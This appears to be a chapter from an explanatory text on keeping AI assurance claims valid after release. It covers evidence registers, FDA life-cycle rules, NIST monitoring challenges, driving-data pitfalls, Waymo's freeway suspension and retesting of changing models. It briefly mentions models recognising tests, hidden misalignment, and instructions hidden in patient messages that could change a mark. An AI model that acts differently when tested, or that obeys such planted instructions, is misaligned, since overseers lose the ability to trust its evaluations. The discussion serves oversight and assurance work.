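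The usual answer is to have somebody else attack the argument. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, instead of only checking those the company chose. The clinics could ask two nurses from elsewhere to spend a week looking for an approved reply that would mislead a patient with an emergency. METR's reviews show that outsiders do reject weak arguments. But METR also agreed that the risk was low in October 2025, October 2026 and November 2026. We can't tell from those reviews how well the process would work if a reviewer thought the risk was high and a company had a valuable product waiting.

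Another objection is false precision. If the clinics are 95% confident in each of their four sub-claims, their confidence in the top claim could still be lower, because all four have to be true. If the sub-claims could fail independently, the chance that they all hold is 0.95⁴, or 81%. It could be as high as 95% if they would all fail together, or as low as 80% if no two would. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that the methods could give implausible results, with little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice.

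It is better to give figures only for the parts someone has measured, such as the forced attempts. Anthropic states its main claims in words, which avoids invented decimals but not the underlying problem. It rates severe hidden misalignment across all contexts as "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, two of which support only "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but not if they share a flaw. Anthropic itself lists one possible flaw, which is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

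Cost is a fair objection to requiring assurance cases everywhere. Few companies could produce a 186-page report or host six outside evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues worry that quality could fall if the number of auditors grows quickly. But the clinics' case fits on a page, and its 200 forced attempts would take only days.

Auditors paid by the company they audit may also hesitate to report bad news. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow independence rules, and a regulator can punish them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want a public-interest body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.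 Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have some interest in the growth of auditing. Their safeguards are still sensible, but the published deadlines for the White House accord include none of them.

There is little direct evidence that assurance cases improve decisions. Nobody seems to have compared similar decisions made with and without one. Britain's offshore platforms have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since safety cases became compulsory, but other rules and technology changed over the same years. For AI, the best evidence is probably METR's May review, which led Anthropic to prepare changes to its report. This is evidence that checking can improve an argument, but not that the review changed what Anthropic did with a model.

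## Keeping the claim supported after release

The clinics' assurance case covers one version of the assistant, one list of 40 replies and a six-month trial. If they approve it in January, by June the developer may have replaced the model, patients may be writing about different problems, and staff may be using the assistant for work that nobody tested. The January results will still be an accurate record, but the clinics may no longer have good reason to believe the claim.

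### Three ways a claim can lapse

A claim can lapse because the *system changes*, as when the developer updates the model, someone edits the prompt, or an engineer adds a tool. The clinics can detect this by sending the live assistant the same 200 urgent messages every week. If it catches 95% of urgent messages, it will flag about 190 of them, and if an update cut the rate to 70%, it would flag about 140. Because the messages stay the same, a large drop must come from a change in the system, even if the developer didn't announce one.

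A claim can also lose its support because the *cases or users change*, which engineers call drift. For example, a flu outbreak might raise the share of urgent messages from 2% to 4%. The assistant would then flag about 134 messages a day instead of 117. This rise would be noticeable, because chance alone would usually keep a week's average between about 109 and 125. Drift can also show up in the languages, lengths and topics of messages, which are easy to count.

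The number of flags is a poor sign of whether the assistant is missing more emergencies, which is the change that matters most. If patients began describing emergencies in ways the assistant didn't recognise, and its catch rate fell to 70%, it would still flag 112 messages a day, which would look ordinary. The weekly test on old messages would not reveal the problem either, so someone has to read new ones. A nurse who spot-checks 50 messages a day from the routine pile would find about ten missed emergencies in a month, up from about two before the drop.

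Finally, people may *use the system outside its stated setting*, even if the system and the patients stay the same. For example, a manager might switch it on at night, or a receptionist might start pasting in notes from phone calls. The clinics can usually spot this in the usage logs, from signs such as messages sent at night or an account at an unlisted site. They will find such uses much more easily if they wrote the setting in terms that software can check.

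### A register of evidence

The clinics need to know which evidence each change affects. They can tie every piece of evidence to a system version and a deployment setting, list the changes that would invalidate it, give it an expiry date, and decide in advance how much to retest.

Srivastava proposes a form for this as part of R-BED, called the *Evidence Validity Register*. Each entry records the claim, the test, the exact configuration, the conditions of the test, its date, its uncertainty, an owner and a date for review. It also lists the components that the evidence depends on and how strongly. When a component changes, the team looks up the effect:

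| Size of the change | If the evidence depends critically on the component | If it depends on it to a lesser degree | If it hardly depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing use until a stated deadline, but can't justify giving the system more authority. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim goes back to "unresolved", and whoever approved the system must reconsider the approval.

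The clinics' case rests on four pieces of evidence. The replay of their own messages depends critically on the model and the prompt. The tests of how soon a nurse reads a flagged message depend on the model to a lesser degree, because a model that flags more messages gives nurses more to read. The nurses' review of the 40 replies doesn't depend on the model at all. With these and similar judgements, four possible changes would have these effects:

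| Evidence | Small fix to the prompt | Minor model update | New model | Replies translated into Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the clinics' messages | Review | Retest | Invalid | No effect |
| 200 forced attempts on the software block | No effect | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Nurses' review of the 40 replies | No effect | No effect | No effect | Invalid |
| Tests that a nurse reads flagged messages within an hour | No effect | Review | Retest | No effect |

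The method works only if someone lists the dependencies correctly. If an entry lists none, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch, which is a sensible default. An incomplete list is more dangerous. If nobody recorded that the one-hour tests depend on the nurses' rota, that evidence would still look current after a cut in staffing.

Someone also has to judge how big each change is, and an AI model's version number is a poor guide to that. In AISI's cyber tests, a later checkpoint with the same product name solved a simulation that the earlier one had failed. The clinics would do better to run their 200 messages through the new version and treat the change as major if many answers differ.

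Small changes can also add up, which Srivastava's table doesn't account for. If each of 20 patches cut the catch rate by half a percentage point, the rate would fall from 95% to 85% without any single patch triggering a retest. Srivastava advises organisations to set a limit on accumulated changes. Comparing each week's score with January's, rather than with the previous week's, would also reveal the decline.

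Expiry dates guard against changes that nobody noticed. Under Srivastava's rules, an approval can't outlast the evidence it depends on. For the most serious uses, the suggested defaults are a daily check of automatic signals, a weekly review by a person, a monthly retest of safeguards, and approval for at most 90 days. These intervals are illustrations rather than findings. The clinics' assistant would fall in this group if a wrong reply could harm a patient before anyone noticed, and the clinics would then have to renew approval halfway through their six-month trial.

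### Planned changes in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have long had to assess changes to their processes, and the FDA applies the same system to AI in its draft guidance of January 2025. The guidance uses the term *life cycle maintenance* for planned work to keep a model fit for its context of use as the model or its surroundings change. Some models adapt by themselves, so manufacturers also have to look for changes that no person made.

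Drug B's manufacturer, for example, uses a model to check the volume in vials from images. Suppose the company switches to a vial supplier whose glass has a slight tint. The tint changes the images, even though the model stays the same. The manufacturer's change management system should detect the switch and assess its effect on the model. Depending on the result, the company may have to repeat some steps of its original plan, including retraining and retesting. If the switch affects the model's performance, the company should also report the change to the FDA as the regulations require.

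The FDA wants the manufacturer to write a plan that lists the performance measures, how often it will check them, and what triggers a retest. The plan should be more detailed for riskier models. The full plan belongs in the factory's quality system, where inspectors can see it. If the model is specific to the product or process, a summary also goes into the application to sell the drug.

Companies can also agree on changes with the FDA in advance, using tools from 2021 international guidance. They propose which features of the model count as fixed conditions and how they will manage changes to them. The FDA can then specify which changes they may make without submitting them first. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on "predetermined change control plans" gives makers of AI-enabled medical devices a similar option.

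Agreeing on changes early saves the company from waiting for a decision each time and ensures that it chooses the retest before it knows whether the new version will pass. The clinics could put the same terms in their contract with the developer, including notice of every update and a list of the tests each kind of update requires. But unlike a factory, which controls its own equipment, the clinics depend on a developer who may change the model for thousands of customers at once.

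### What NIST found about monitoring

Most organisations have less guidance than drug makers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published as NIST AI 800-4, collected practitioners' accounts of what makes monitoring difficult. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from outside government. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the material by theme. They arrived at six kinds of monitoring:

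| Category | What it covers | A check at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The weekly 200 messages |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | How long messages wait in the queue |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether nurses still catch planted errors |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Whether instructions hidden in a message can change its mark |
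| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Who can read stored messages |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some groups of patients stop writing |

People report that they mostly know what to monitor for functionality but want better methods, and that they are less sure what to monitor for compliance. Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, so Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected them. This matters for the clinics because their safeguards depend on nurses.

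In every category, organisations lack trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, can't see enough of how models work, and share too little information. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Practitioners also named obstacles such as cost, a shortage of qualified staff, competitive pressure and the pace of new releases.

Poor information sharing would probably cause the clinics the most trouble. The developer may not know how the clinics use the assistant, and the clinics may not know what the developer has changed. Privacy law may prevent the clinics from sending the developer the messages that would explain a failure. Some use does not appear in an organisation's logs because employees use AI services through personal accounts. Participants were unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly, so the clinics should decide in advance who may switch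 the assistant off.

The report is good evidence that practitioners face these problems. It doesn't measure how common each one is, and counts of workshop comments partly reflect who attended.

### Why data from use are not automatically an evaluation

People often want to judge a running system by the data it produces. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that records collected for monitoring or legal compliance often can't support a comparison between systems. It examines automated driving, where three sources of public evidence look alike but support different claims.

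Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report *disengagements*, which are occasions when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The department says the reports aren't designed for comparing companies. They leave out simulation, private roads, other states and all driving under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service.

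Federal regulators collect reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, under a rule called the Standing General Order. Researchers can also divide crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with an estimate for human drivers, as in Waymo's comparison.

| Source | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement reports | Safety drivers took over this often in this company's tests | This company's cars are safer than that company's |
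| Federal crash reports | These crashes happened and may need investigation | This company's cars crash more often per mile |
| Crash rates adjusted for miles | These cars crashed less than human drivers would have on similar roads | They would also crash less elsewhere |

Lin and colleagues trace the unsupported claims to several kinds of mismatch. A *construct mismatch* occurs when the recorded event isn't the quality of interest. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, but its testing may well be safer.

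An *exposure mismatch* occurs when people compare event counts without accounting for differences in the opportunity for those events to occur. If one company reports 40 crashes over 20 million miles and another reports 10 over 1 million, the second has fewer crashes but five times the crash rate.

Even rates can mislead when there is a *domain mismatch*, such as when one fleet drives in quiet suburbs and the other in a city centre. A *capture mismatch* arises when organisations record events differently. For example, a company with better sensors could look worse because it detects more minor scrapes. Companies also vary in how much they can learn about a crash, early reports may contain errors, and several reports may describe the same crash.

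The company that runs the cars has the best data on miles and conditions, but it also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude such companies, because outsiders often can't make a good comparison without their data, but they ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

Their remedy is an *evaluation contract*, a written statement of what must be true before anyone treats the data as evidence for a claim. It starts with the claim and specifies:

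- the capability in question and the outcome that represents it
- the opportunities over which to count that outcome
- the conditions the claim covers
- how people or software detect, classify and record events
- who has access to the data, who builds the comparison and who can check it

Suppose one of the clinics' sites logs 12 missed emergencies in three months and another logs 3. The first site may receive four times as many messages, or have older patients. The second may count only cases that ended in hospital, or its nurses may have stopped looking at the routine pile. The log is still worth keeping, because each entry records a failure that someone can investigate. To compare the sites, the clinics would need the number of urgent messages at each and the same method of finding misses. They should start recording both before the trial, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

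The contract is still only a concept. Lin and colleagues tested no systems with it, and it doesn't specify how closely two settings must match for a fair comparison. But California's new reporting rules, adopted in April, address some of the same problems. They focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and require companies to report miles driven. The version proposed in February defined hard braking as a measured drop in speed, which depends less on a safety driver's caution than a disengagement does.

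### Waymo's halt on freeways

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in late 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. It recalled its software in June. By then it had reported more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Freeway rides resumed in July, after Waymo said it had improved the software's handling of construction zones. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) gives the full sequence.

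On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" because of the repeated entries into construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

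The halt is a clear example of people changing a claim's scope in response to events after release. Before November, Waymo's operational design domain for paying passengers included freeways in those five areas. Afterwards it covered only surface streets, where the cars still make more than half a million trips a week. Stopping in other states made sense even though California's order didn't apply there, because cars elsewhere might well make the same mistake. Continuing on city streets was also reasonable to the extent that the fault was specific to freeways.

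The problem may not have been entirely specific to freeways. In November, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Police also direct traffic by hand on city streets, so keeping the cars off freeways does not by itself solve the hand-signal problem.

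These events don't contradict Waymo's record of fewer injury crashes. The Route 101 case is an example of construct mismatch. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided there, so a crash count could not have revealed the danger to the road workers. The events also don't show that Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) puts the number of entries behind the freeway recall at 11, but that count has no denominator and no human comparison. California didn't need a comparison to act, because cars were driving towards road workers and the earlier fix had not stopped them.

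Srivastava treats every fix as a new claim that needs its own evidence. Waymo's July update implied that its cars could now handle freeway construction, but this proved wrong just over three months later. To return, Waymo has to show the state that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Hale reported at the end of November that the freeway recall had no final fix, and neither Waymo nor the state appears to have announced a return by early December.

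### When models change every month

Many organisations would object that they can't keep retesting, because developers release new models faster than anyone can evaluate them. If a full evaluation takes three weeks and the model changes every four, the evaluators will spend most of their time retesting.

Customers can partly solve this problem by not accepting every update. If the clinics can stay on the old version while they test the new one, they never have to use an untested version. Adopting every third monthly update would cut the testing by two-thirds. The clinics would get improvements later, though, and a developer may withdraw old versions or need to fix a security flaw at once.

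*Proportional retesting* reduces the work further. Suppose the clinics run last month's 30,000 messages through both versions, and the two give different marks to 3% of them. At a minute each, nurses could read those 900 messages in 15 hours, instead of the 500 hours needed for all 30,000. Only the disagreements can show which version sorted these messages better. If the new version catches eight urgent messages that the old one missed, and misses five that the old one caught, it catches three more overall. The clinics would not learn how many urgent messages both versions missed, so they still need an occasional labelled sample.

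*Staged release* means giving a new version to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This is much more useful to a large developer than to a small customer. If the clinics sent 5% of their messages to a new version, it would receive about one urgent message a day. A fall in the catch rate from 95% to 85% would add only three misses in a month, which could easily be chance. A developer with 500 such customers could send the new version 500 urgent messages a day, and the same fall would raise the misses from 25 a day to 75. Nurses would still need to read the messages in that 5% to find the misses. The clinics should ask to join at a later stage and to see the results from the earlier ones.

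California now requires a company to test automated vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to carry the public (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, a person would have about 0.2 crashes in that distance, so these phases will mainly reveal common faults. For rarer faults, the rules let the department restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions after release.

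The objection is strongest for claims that take a long time to support. Nobody can run an eight-week patient trial on a model that will be replaced after four weeks, or count 30,000 urgent messages for every version. Developers can make such claims depend mainly on parts of the system that change slowly. A new model would invalidate the clinics' replay, but their review of the 40 replies would still hold, and they would only need to check that their tests of the software block still apply. If the assistant wrote its own replies, the clinics might have to restart a four-year count with each new model.
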